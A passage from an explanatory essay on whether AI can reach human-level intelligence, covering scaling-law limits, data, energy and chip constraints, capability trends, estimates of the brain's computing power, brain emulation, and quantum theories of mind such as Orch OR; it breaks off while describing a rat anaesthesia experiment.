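L_∞ is the floor, the loss that remains however much computation is used, A is a constant, and α is the exponent. Only the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as computation grows. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), fits that leave out the floor can easily understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. If the true exponent were 0.1, halving the part above the floor would take about 1,000 times more computation, not a million. A floor therefore reduces the computation needed for further progress, but it also limits how much further the loss can fall.

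Researchers also changed their minds about how to use extra computation. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into bigger models, with size growing as C^0.71, where C is the training computation. Training computation is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of data, so a hundredfold increase would go towards a model 26 times larger and less than four times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow equally, which for the same increase means about ten times each. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat an earlier 280-billion-parameter model that had used about the same computation but much less data.

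This made models better, but it also made data run out faster. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that their equations contradict each other at very large scales, because the loss predicted from computation eventually falls below what the available data would allow. They expected their predictions to fail before that point, and warned that its location depends heavily on the exact exponents. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise treats a scaling law as a local description of experiments, not a universal theorem. The law therefore cannot show that progress will continue or where it will stop.

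### Dettmers on the limits of hardware

Tim Dettmers, who is known for methods for running AI models on less hardware, published an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen* in December 2025. Its starting point, reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), is that "computation is physical" and that people who discuss superintelligence tend to treat it as an abstract idea.

A chip has to move numbers from memory to the circuits that use them, and this takes time and energy that grow with distance. Engineers have made arithmetic much faster and more energy-efficient, but they have had less success with moving data. Dettmers argues that recent gains in AI chips came largely from steps that nobody can repeat indefinitely, such as using shorter numbers. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16, so there is little left to cut. He expected the useful scaling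 of models to end within a year or two.

An earlier forecast by Dettmers was too pessimistic. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *comments on the singularity is nowhere near* quotes him as predicting that computing would hit hard physical limits "within a couple of years" and that models would not improve much after that. Epoch AI now estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023.

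That growth is less steady than it sounds. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Dettmers writes on his blog that Blackwell uses his own research on short numbers, and he thinks gains of this sort will run out. Chips kept improving after the point when he once expected them to stop, but one jump doesn't show that the next generation will bring another.

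In January 2026, Dettmers wrote that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, should produce more than 90% of people's code and text. But he disagrees that this leads to AGI.

### Data, electricity, chips and money

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reprints the 12 main findings of the November 2026 report, the first of which is about scaling. The panel credits scaling with the chief advances of the past five years but finds that it is "running into data and compute constraints", which are moving the leading work towards reasoning. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) describes these constraints as a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive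 cost of computation for the largest models. Its headline goes further than the panel, which also wrote that the next five years could surprise people as much as the last five if the pace holds.

**Text data.** Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public internet holds the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of good human-written text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. If computation grows fivefold a year and developers divide it equally between model size and data, the data must grow by √5, or about 2.2 times, each year. At that rate, a developer starting from 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2027. Developers can also reuse text. A 2023 study by Niklas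 Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using new text, although the benefit then fades.

**Electricity.** Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about New York State's peak demand. Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) reports that all data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and cites an International Energy Agency forecast of roughly 950 by 2030. That is growth of about 14% a year, far slower than the growth in AI computation, so developers will need much more efficient chips or more electricity than the agency expects. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and power grids can take longer to expand.

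**Chips.** The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI, down from about six times in 2023. Training computation is growing by about five times a year, so the largest training runs must use a share of the world's new chips that doubles each year, unless they run for longer. At that rate, a run that needs 1% of the supply today would need 32% in five years, and companies also need chips to serve customers. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta plans one equal to 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be an increase of about 2.5 times in 14 months, while the trend in training would require more than six times.

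Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $525 billion in five years. That is more than twice the $230 billion that five large technology companies together spent on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

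Epoch AI nevertheless expects the trends it tracks to continue through 2030. Developers may sustain them by using more of each data centre for a single run, linking several sites or training for longer. But none of these can double every year for long, so the fivefold growth in training computation will probably slow within several years even if no new obstacle appears. Whether AI then stalls depends on how much developers can gain in other ways.

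### Ways around the shortages

The most important of these is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A developer starts with an LLM, has it attempt mathematics or programming problems many times, and adjusts its parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. This requires problems and a way to check the answers, but not human-written solutions. Developers have thus accepted much of Sutton's case, but they start from human text, which he considers a poor foundation, and the finished model still doesn't keep learning from each job.

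Developers can also spend more computation when someone uses the model. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, if the attempts are independent, is:

1 − 0.9^k

This comes to 88% for 20 attempts and 98.5% for 40. Returns diminish here too, because the second 20 attempts take as much computation as the first but add only about ten percentage points. Without a reliable check, the user would have many answers and no way to choose between them. Longer reasoning also needs chips and electricity, so it relieves the shortage of text more than the shortage of hardware.

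Synthetic data, which models generate for training, offers another way round the text shortage. Dettmers himself used it when he and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI wanted to train a coding agent but at first had only 32 graphics chips. They gave a larger model correct code and told it, falsely, that there was a bug somewhere below a randomly chosen function. The model found things to improve anyway. They then had it describe the supposed problem and solve it again from that description. If the two solutions overlapped even partly, they used the result as training data. The method can adapt a model of 32 billion parameters to a company's private code in a few days on a graphics chip, and Dettmers reports that the adapted model equals or beats the larger one on that code.

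This example does not show that synthetic data can improve the best models, because the larger model had to exist first. The evidence on the wider data shortage is also mixed. *2026 AI Index*, an online summary of Stanford's yearly AI Index by AI Info Trend (2026), describes synthetic data and better data selection as easing the bottlenecks, but the AI100 panel still counts data among the constraints.

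Better engineering can also replace scale. Before that project, Dettmers worked with a model of eight billion parameters that fixed almost none of the software bugs in a standard test. It often misspelled the names of functions it tried to look up. Matching its requests to the nearest real name raised its success rate to 7%, ensuring its commands ended properly raised it to 14%, and similar repairs raised it to 24%, all without a larger model. Across the industry, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from about $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Entrepreneur Middle East. Efficiency quickly makes existing abilities cheaper, but the best models keep getting more expensive to train because developers spend the savings on more computation.

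### Whether progress has slowed

If today's methods were already stalling, broad measures of ability should show it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one scale. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the scores together, so it can compare models that have no tests in common.

In the November 2026 edition, the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning have gained only six points a year. This gap gives the critics some support, since the older recipe alone would have brought much slower progress, though developers have also put their best efforts into reasoning models since then. The overall rise counts against the prediction that LLMs would stall once that recipe weakened, because LLMs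 with added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have kept improving.

The index has no natural unit, so a steady gain of 14 points a year does not mean that usefulness grows steadily. It also measures only what its tests cover. A model could improve at exam questions every month while getting no better at learning on the job, the ability Sutton thinks is missing.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress more concretely. It times skilled people on tasks, mainly in software, and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, reports that this length has doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its statistical model, which lowered the estimates for recent systems by up to 20%. At the faster pace, a 20% reduction equals only about a month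 of progress.

However, work that passes a test may still be unacceptable. When METR asked people who maintain software projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed automatic tests, they would have rejected about half. METR's time horizons also have an upper limit. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks do not give reliable measurements above that length. METR's figures therefore cannot show whether progress has slowed since the spring. Epoch AI's index, which extends further, shows no slowdown up to November.

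## The view that no fundamental obstacle exists

Many scientists and philosophers think that a digital computer could, in principle, match human intelligence. Their main argument comes from physics:

1. The brain is a physical system, and everything it does follows from physical laws.
2. A computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as anyone likes.
3. An accurate enough simulation of a brain, given the same kinds of input, would produce the same kinds of output.
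4. A computer could therefore do whatever a brain does.

### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

The claim that computers can simulate any finite physical system is a version of the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. Unlike the original Church–Turing thesis, Deutsch's principle is about nature. It holds that a universal computing machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system.

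Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary digital machine cannot perfectly reproduce quantities that vary continuously. The distinction matters little here, because ordinary computers can compute whatever quantum computers can and, as Turing argued, imitating a system does not require an exact copy.

The principle is a conjecture, as Landgrebe and Smith say. Proving it would require knowing the complete laws of physics and showing that a computer can work out their consequences. The evidence for it is that the known laws seem to be computable and that nobody has designed a realistic machine more powerful than a Turing machine. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (Broersma, Stepney and Wendin, 2017) examined proposals for such machines and found that each relied on something physically unavailable.

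One of these designs takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for its second, an eighth for its third, and so on. After one second it has completed infinitely many steps, so a user can check whether its program ever stopped. But the energy needed for each step grows without limit. Another design sends a computer into a region of curved spacetime where it can run forever while its owner waits a finite time. That computer would need unlimited memory and would have to run without ever breaking down.

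Broersma and colleagues also warn against treating every feature of an equation as a feature of the world. Biologists sometimes model the size of an animal population as a continuous quantity, although animals come in whole numbers. The infinitely many digits of a voltage might likewise exist only in the mathematics. This does not rule out a non-computable process that nobody has thought to exploit, and if Penrose's non-computable collapse exists, the principle is false.

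### What a simulation would cost

The argument from physics does not establish how much computing power is needed. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published a roadmap for whole-brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's activity from its measured structure. Carlsmith (2020) reports their estimates of the computing power needed to run such a model, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

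The table compares some of them with LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LineShine has 22,680 nodes with a peak speed of about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, or 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s in total. The last column assumes that LineShine always runs at this peak.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s needed | Time to simulate one second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|
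| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 0.0004 seconds |
| Individual neurons and their electrical spikes | 10^18 | 0.4 seconds |
| Chemical reactions in cells | 10^25 | 42 days |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | about 10^17 years |

The argument from physics is safest at the level of single molecules, where the simulation leaves out very little, but nobody could ever run that simulation. Coarser models are practical to run, but they require evidence that the details they omit do not matter for thought, which physics alone cannot provide. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie somewhere between spiking neurons and cell chemistry. The computing power needed varies by a factor of ten million across that range, and people who attend such workshops are probably more optimistic than most.

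### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used the possibility of emulation to argue that human-level AI will arrive:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Absent defeaters, there will therefore be AI before long.

He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. An emulation only has to simulate the brain's inner workings closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He calls the brain a machine because, like other organs, it appears to consist of parts that obey laws.

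Chalmers supports the second step with the idea that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes to any degree of accuracy, which is the conjecture again. He adds that science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit. But steady progress so far does not establish that science will be able to do this for the human brain.

Some people, like Penrose, think the brain does something no digital computer can. Chalmers replies that engineers might build a machine that does it too. This reply preserves the conclusion that AI is possible, but it gives up the claim that a digital computer is enough.

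Chalmers defines intelligence purely in terms of behaviour, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had minds. This lets him set aside Searle's objection about understanding. He takes more seriously the possibility that something non-physical, which nobody can copy, helps control the brain. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

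Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or miracles, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He accepts that critics could say evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complicated to repeat.

Evolution's success on Earth is little evidence of how much luck it needed. Even if intelligent life arises on only one suitable planet in a billion, everyone who asks the question will be living on a planet where it arose. Abilities that evolved separately in several kinds of animal would be better evidence, because such repeated success is hard to put down to luck. The argument from evolution does rebut the view that intelligence needs something outside nature, but it gives little idea of how long engineers will take.

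### What Chalmers counts as a defeater

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He excludes other obstacles because the claim "there will be AI unless something prevents it" would be almost empty. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People might lose interest in building AI, or governments might use legal, financial or military means to stop it. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely.

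An AI winter would fit this description while it lasted, because funders would no longer be willing to pay. Chalmers's argument is therefore compatible with several more winters. He acknowledged that every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and that optimism had repeatedly given way to disappointment. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

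### Why AI need not copy the brain

An independent argument is by analogy with flight. Engineers built aircraft without copying birds' feathers or flapping wings. Similarly, a machine might do what people do without working as a brain does. If so, AI could succeed even if brain emulation turned out to be impossible. The brain might use some non-computable process to solve a problem that a computer can solve in another way.

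The comparison depends on being able to describe a task separately from whatever performs it. Flight is easy to describe this way, and Carlsmith tries to describe thinking this way too, by defining tasks through their inputs and outputs. One example is to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, write code that solves it. Another is to review a randomly chosen *Nature* submission within a week, as well as an average reviewer would.

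The comparison with aircraft also assumes that a design unlike the brain can do the whole job and that engineers can find it with reasonable resources. Early aircraft builders could test a wing in a wind tunnel and quickly see whether it produced lift. Nobody has an equally good test for general intelligence, and van Rooij and colleagues dispute that any practical search would find the right program. LLMs partly support the comparison, since they write software and hold conversations without copying the brain. But the brain is still the only known system that does everything a person can do.

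An AI system may not need every human ability to keep its funding, just as airlines have never needed aircraft that can do everything a bird can.

### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the charity then called Open Philanthropy. He wanted to find an amount of computing power that would be enough for any task the brain performs, given the right software. He compares this to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in an existing one. The same number would be enough, but a better design might need fewer.

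His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), describes four methods:

| Method | Estimate in FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Model the signals between brain cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scale up from the retina | 10^12 to 10^20 |
| Scale up from the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Use the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling | about 10^21 |
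| Compare communication in brains and computers | 10^14 or less, up to 3 × 10^17 |

Some estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain start with a part whose work computers can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scale up to the whole brain.

Carlsmith gives most weight to modelling the signals. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he estimates that an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. So between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives:

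10^13 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

A model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, and multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives the same range. He thinks learning probably fits within that range too. The brain also signals in other ways, such as through chemicals that spread through the spaces between cells, but these tend to be slower or less precise, so he expects them to add little to the total.

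The estimate from the visual cortex starts with an artificial network that uses about 10^9 operations to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle case then adds two guesses, which he calls "very made-up": that matching human accuracy would take 100 times more computation, and that the brain devotes between 0.01% and 0.1% of its capacity to this work. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

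The ceiling comes from Landauer's principle, a law of physics under which erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most:

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

If each operation erases about eight bits, the upper limit is roughly 10^21 operations a second. This limit is not certain, because a computer can in theory calculate while erasing very few bits, and the brain may not use anything like these operations.

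Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%. On his central estimate, LineShine has the raw computing power of about 2,700 brains:

(2.7 × 10^18) / 10^15 = 2,700

If the answer were 10^21, matching one brain would take about 370 LineShines, which would be extremely expensive but still possible in principle.

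The comparison leaves out memory and the movement of data, which can matter more than arithmetic. When Feng and colleagues ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, it performed 2.4 × 10^16 operations a second, about 1% of those nodes' peak speed. Neurons send huge numbers of tiny messages, but supercomputer networks work best with large ones.

The comparison also leaves out the software. An AI system needs far more computation to learn a task than to perform it once. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that took about 10^19 operations to train and uses about 10^10 to classify a picture, a billion times fewer. He warns that his estimates do not imply that human-level AI is close, since computers may be fast enough to run such a program before anyone knows how to create it.

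### Imitating a single neuron

Attempts to reproduce neurons and small brains test more directly how much detail matters. In a 2021 study, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of one type of neuron from the rat cortex, the brain's outer layer. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict when the model neuron would fire, to the nearest millisecond. An accurate network needed five to eight layers. When they removed one kind of receptor from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

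The networks matched the spikes of a simulated neuron, not a living one. The simulated neuron's synapses also had fixed strengths, so the networks did not have to reproduce the effects of learning. Testing them against a living neuron would be much harder, because neuroscientists cannot yet control or record all its inputs at once.

Carlsmith notes that an earlier version of this work could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, or 10^10 per neuron. That is 10,000 times the top of the range he allowed. But a deep network is only one way to imitate a neuron, and another way may need less computation. The study is a reason to take high estimates seriously, but it is also evidence that a digital program can closely imitate a complicated neuron.

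### The worm and the fly

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which must produce them through the same internal causes. An LLM trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. It might copy the writer's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out. Emulation tests whether scientists have captured how a brain works, whereas AI needs only the right outputs.

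The worm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to simulate, because it has only 302 neurons and biologists published a map of their connections, called a connectome, in 1986. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project to simulate the animal, told him that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models that combined the worm's wiring with a simulated body could reproduce specific behaviours, but not all of them.

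Simulating 302 neurons takes little computing power by modern standards, so a lack of it cannot explain this slow progress. Zanichelli and colleagues favour missing data as the explanation. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but it omits much of the information about how strongly they affect one another and how their behaviour changes. Most models also omit neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of neurons. As long as these measurements are missing, the failure to model the worm is not strong evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's view that living systems cannot be modelled.

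The fruit fly has a much larger brain, with roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses according to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026). In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model that combined the fly's connectome with very simple artificial neurons. When they switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The model matched known pathways for feeding and grooming, although it left out neuromodulators and assumed that neurons are silent until something stimulates them.

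Researchers have since connected the fly's wiring to simulated bodies. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller built around the connectome that moves a simulated fly. But when researchers adjust a controller until it walks, the adjustments may contribute more to the walking than the wiring does. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026) avoids this problem by reporting behaviour from a connectome that nobody had trained. This is stronger evidence that wiring carries much of what a fly needs to turn sensations into movements. That is only part of what a fly does, however, and a model of it falls well short of a copy of an individual fly with its own memories.

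Some public claims have gone further. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites a Verge article from the same year headlined "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer".

### Models on the scale of the human brain

Feng and colleagues' model, CerebroSim, has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain. It also follows the brain's large-scale layout, which they took from magnetic resonance imaging. These scans show bundles of fibres but not individual synapses, so the program has to generate the detailed wiring itself. The model therefore does not contain any person's actual connections, so it cannot hold that person's knowledge or skills.

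Other whole-brain models divide the brain into regions and simulate the overall activity of each. They can reproduce patterns seen in brain scans, such as the differences between sleep and waking. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026) notes that these models typically do not yet explain how the brain performs any specific mental task.

The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 a neuron by 2030, which would bring the total down to $86 billion.

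A map would still not show how the neurons behave. No method has recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Without such recordings, researchers have to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

More data about the brain might not be enough either. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. The methods found interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processed information. A brain emulation could work without anyone understanding it, but its builders would still need to know which details they could safely leave out.

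Whole-brain emulation is a possible route to AGI that does not depend on LLMs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that emulation faces different bottlenecks from machine learning, so a stall in one need not stop the other. The paper also reports that Sandberg and Bostrom gave emulation about a 50% chance of arriving by 2064. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. If LLMs stalled in the next few years, emulation would come far too late to help the investors who had funded them.

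## Experiments on quantum effects in the brain

If thought relied on unusual quantum effects, a computer might not be able to do everything a brain does. Such effects would stop AI only if four claims were true:

1. Quantum effects beyond ordinary chemistry occur in neurons.
2. They last long enough to influence what neurons do.
3. They contribute to thought.
4. No machine could reproduce them.

The first claim must involve more than ordinary chemistry, because quantum mechanics governs every chemical bond. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026), a critical review, cites reports that quantum effects play a useful part in photosynthesis and in birds' sense of magnetic fields. The idea is therefore not absurd, but it needs separate evidence from neurons. Most of the experiments concern Orch OR, Penrose and Hameroff's theory that consciousness arises when quantum superpositions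 in microtubules collapse.

### Light from microtubules

The best evidence for the first claim comes from tryptophan, a component of proteins that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. Microtubules are built from two-part units called tubulin dimers, each of which contains eight tryptophans. *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures* (Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) calculated that many tryptophans in a microtubule can share the energy of one absorbed photon and emit light faster than a single one would. This effect, called superradiance, is quantum because the shared state is a superposition of states in which different tryptophans hold the energy.

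Faster emission should increase the quantum yield, the fraction of absorbed photons that come out again:

QY = Γ / (Γ + Γ_nr)

Γ is the rate at which the molecules emit light, and Γ_nr is the rate at which they lose the energy in other ways. The team measured the yield in a buffer solution at two wavelengths:

| Sample | Yield at 280 nm | Yield at 295 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Tryptophan alone | 12.4 ± 1.1% | 11.4 ± 1.1% |
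| Tubulin dimers | 10.6 ± 0.6% | 10.9 ± 1.3% |
| Microtubules | 17.6 ± 2.1% | 14.7 ± 1.6% |

The yield was 66% higher in microtubules than in dimers at 280 nanometres, and 35% higher at 295 nanometres, where only tryptophan absorbs. The results agree only roughly with theory. The model predicted that the yield would rise slightly when tryptophans come together in a dimer, but the measured yield fell. Microtubules also scatter light, so each figure for them is the average of an upper and a lower limit. *Engineering quantum optical responses of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations and ultraviolet spectroscopy* (2026) describes a new measurement of the difference between dimers and microtubules at 280 nanometres, again with upper and lower limits.

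These experiments used purified protein, not neurons. Babcock and colleagues have only calculations for larger structures, such as the bundles of microtubules in nerve fibres, and in these calculations heat cancels most of the benefit. Increasing the number of tryptophans in a bundle from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the predicted yield by only about 1%. It is also unclear what would supply the ultraviolet light in a brain. Living cells give off extremely faint light, but the team says the connection between this light and tryptophan networks is "far from clear".

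The distances are also short. Aarat Kalra and colleagues found in 2023 that energy from absorbed light travels about 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule, less than the 8-nanometre length of one dimer. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane cut this to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. Supporters of Orch OR had predicted that anaesthetics would dampen quantum effects in microtubules, so this result counts in their favour. But the theory needs a superposition across billions of dimers.

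*Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026), a review of the wider field, calls microtubules an "interesting but unresolved photophysical candidate". That seems fair, since purified microtubules probably show collective quantum effects under ultraviolet light, but nobody has established that living neurons use these effects.

### Tegmark's calculation

The usual objection to the second claim is that the brain is too warm and wet to maintain quantum coherence. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999, published in a journal in 2000), the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how quickly quantum states in the brain would lose coherence.

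His example is a tiny grain in water, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule to bounce off the grain barely moves it, but the molecule's new path depends on where the grain was. This dependence destroys the superposition for all practical purposes. A system can therefore lose coherence almost immediately while exchanging very little energy with its surroundings.

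When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its outer membrane, which is roughly 10 nanometres thick. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, all these ions would be in a superposition of inside and outside. A single collision involving any of them would give the neuron's state away, which takes about:

τ ≈ 1 / (N n σ v)

N is the number of ions in superposition, n is the density of particles that might hit them, σ is the size of the target each ion presents, and v is the speed of the particles. A single ion would keep its superposition for about 10^-14 seconds, so a million ions would keep theirs for about 10^-20 seconds.

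Tegmark also considered a kink, a disturbance in electric charge that travels along a microtubule, in a superposition of positions at least 24 nanometres apart. He calculated that the nearest ion in the surrounding fluid would destroy this superposition in about 10^-13 seconds. The brain processes he compared it with take 10^-3 to 10^-1 seconds. A kink takes about 5 × 10^-7 seconds to cross even a short microtubule, which is about five million times as long as its superposition would last.

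Tegmark added that a better-protected quantum process elsewhere in the brain could not make consciousness quantum, because it would lose coherence as soon as it communicated with neurons. This argument is weaker than his calculation, because the process could finish a computation before losing coherence, as a quantum computer does before someone reads out the answer.

### The reply from supporters of Orch OR

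Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002), agreed that a neuron cannot stay in a superposition of firing and not firing, and said that Orch OR does not need it to. They objected that Tegmark's microtubule calculation was about the wrong superposition. In Orch OR, tubulin molecules are in a superposition of two shapes, and the two versions of each atomic nucleus need to be only about 10^-15 metres apart. In Tegmark's formula, halving the separation doubles the time, so this change alone gives:

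10^-13 × (2.4 × 10^-8 / 10^-15) = 2.4 × 10^-6 seconds

They also accounted for the surrounding water, which weakens electric forces and so lengthens the time by another factor of ten. They treated tubulin as having separated positive and negative charges instead of a net charge. Their corrected estimate was 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds.

That is still between 250 and 2,500 times too short for the 25 milliseconds that Penrose and Hameroff often use. To close the gap, Hagan and colleagues proposed that a gel of the protein actin surrounds bundles of microtubules and orders the nearby water, which keeps ions that would disturb coherence about ten times further away. The gel would later turn back to liquid and release the result. This raised their estimate to between 10 and 100 milliseconds. They also suggested that the cell's energy supply could maintain coherence, as a power source does in a laser.

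Hagan and colleagues also objected that Tegmark's formula gives coherence times that shrink to zero as the temperature approaches absolute zero, whereas physicists find that cold protects quantum states. This is a good reason to distrust the formula, but they calculated their own longer coherence times with a corrected version that has the same fault.

Their choice of separation is also doubtful. *Conscious active inference II* (Wiest and Puniani, 2025), a review that favours Orch OR, says that Penrose and Hameroff assumed a shape change that moves parts of the tubulin by 0.2 nanometres, which is 200,000 times the separation in the revised calculation. If the atoms are that far apart in the superposition, the corrected estimate before adding the gel falls to between 5 × 10^-11 and 5 × 10^-10 seconds.

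| Calculation | Time before coherence is lost |
|---|---|
| Tegmark, firing neuron | 10^-20 to 10^-19 seconds |
| Tegmark, microtubule | 10^-13 seconds |
| Hagan and colleagues, microtubule | 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds |
| Hagan and colleagues, microtubule in gel | 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds |

*Quantum Models of Mind*, another comparison of estimates, gives a coherence time of 10^-9 seconds for a microtubule disturbed by ions in one model and 10^-16 seconds in another. Overall, estimates for microtubules differ by a factor of up to 10^15, and only measurements can settle the matter. Ma and Wang cite an experiment in which a quantum state in microtubules lasted about 10^-8 seconds. But this was an excited state of electrons, not a superposition of protein shapes, and a molecule can stay excited for that long without staying coherent.

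Since 2014 Penrose and Hameroff have also considered much faster collapses, lasting about 10^-7 seconds, whose combined rhythm would produce the slower rhythms of the brain. A faster collapse requires more mass in superposition. According to Ma and Wang, the number of tubulins required rises from 2 × 10^10 to about 10^15, roughly a ten-thousandth of all the tubulin in the brain. The coherence could be shorter but would have to extend over about 50,000 times as many molecules.

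### A drug that delays anaesthesia

Experiments with anaesthetics bear on the third claim, that quantum effects contribute to thought. If anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might make animals harder to anaesthetise. Khan, Huang and colleagues tested this on eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024). They exposed each rat to the anaesthetic isoflurane in several sessions before and after an injection of the drug, and timed how long the rat took to lose the ability to turn over when placed on its back. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

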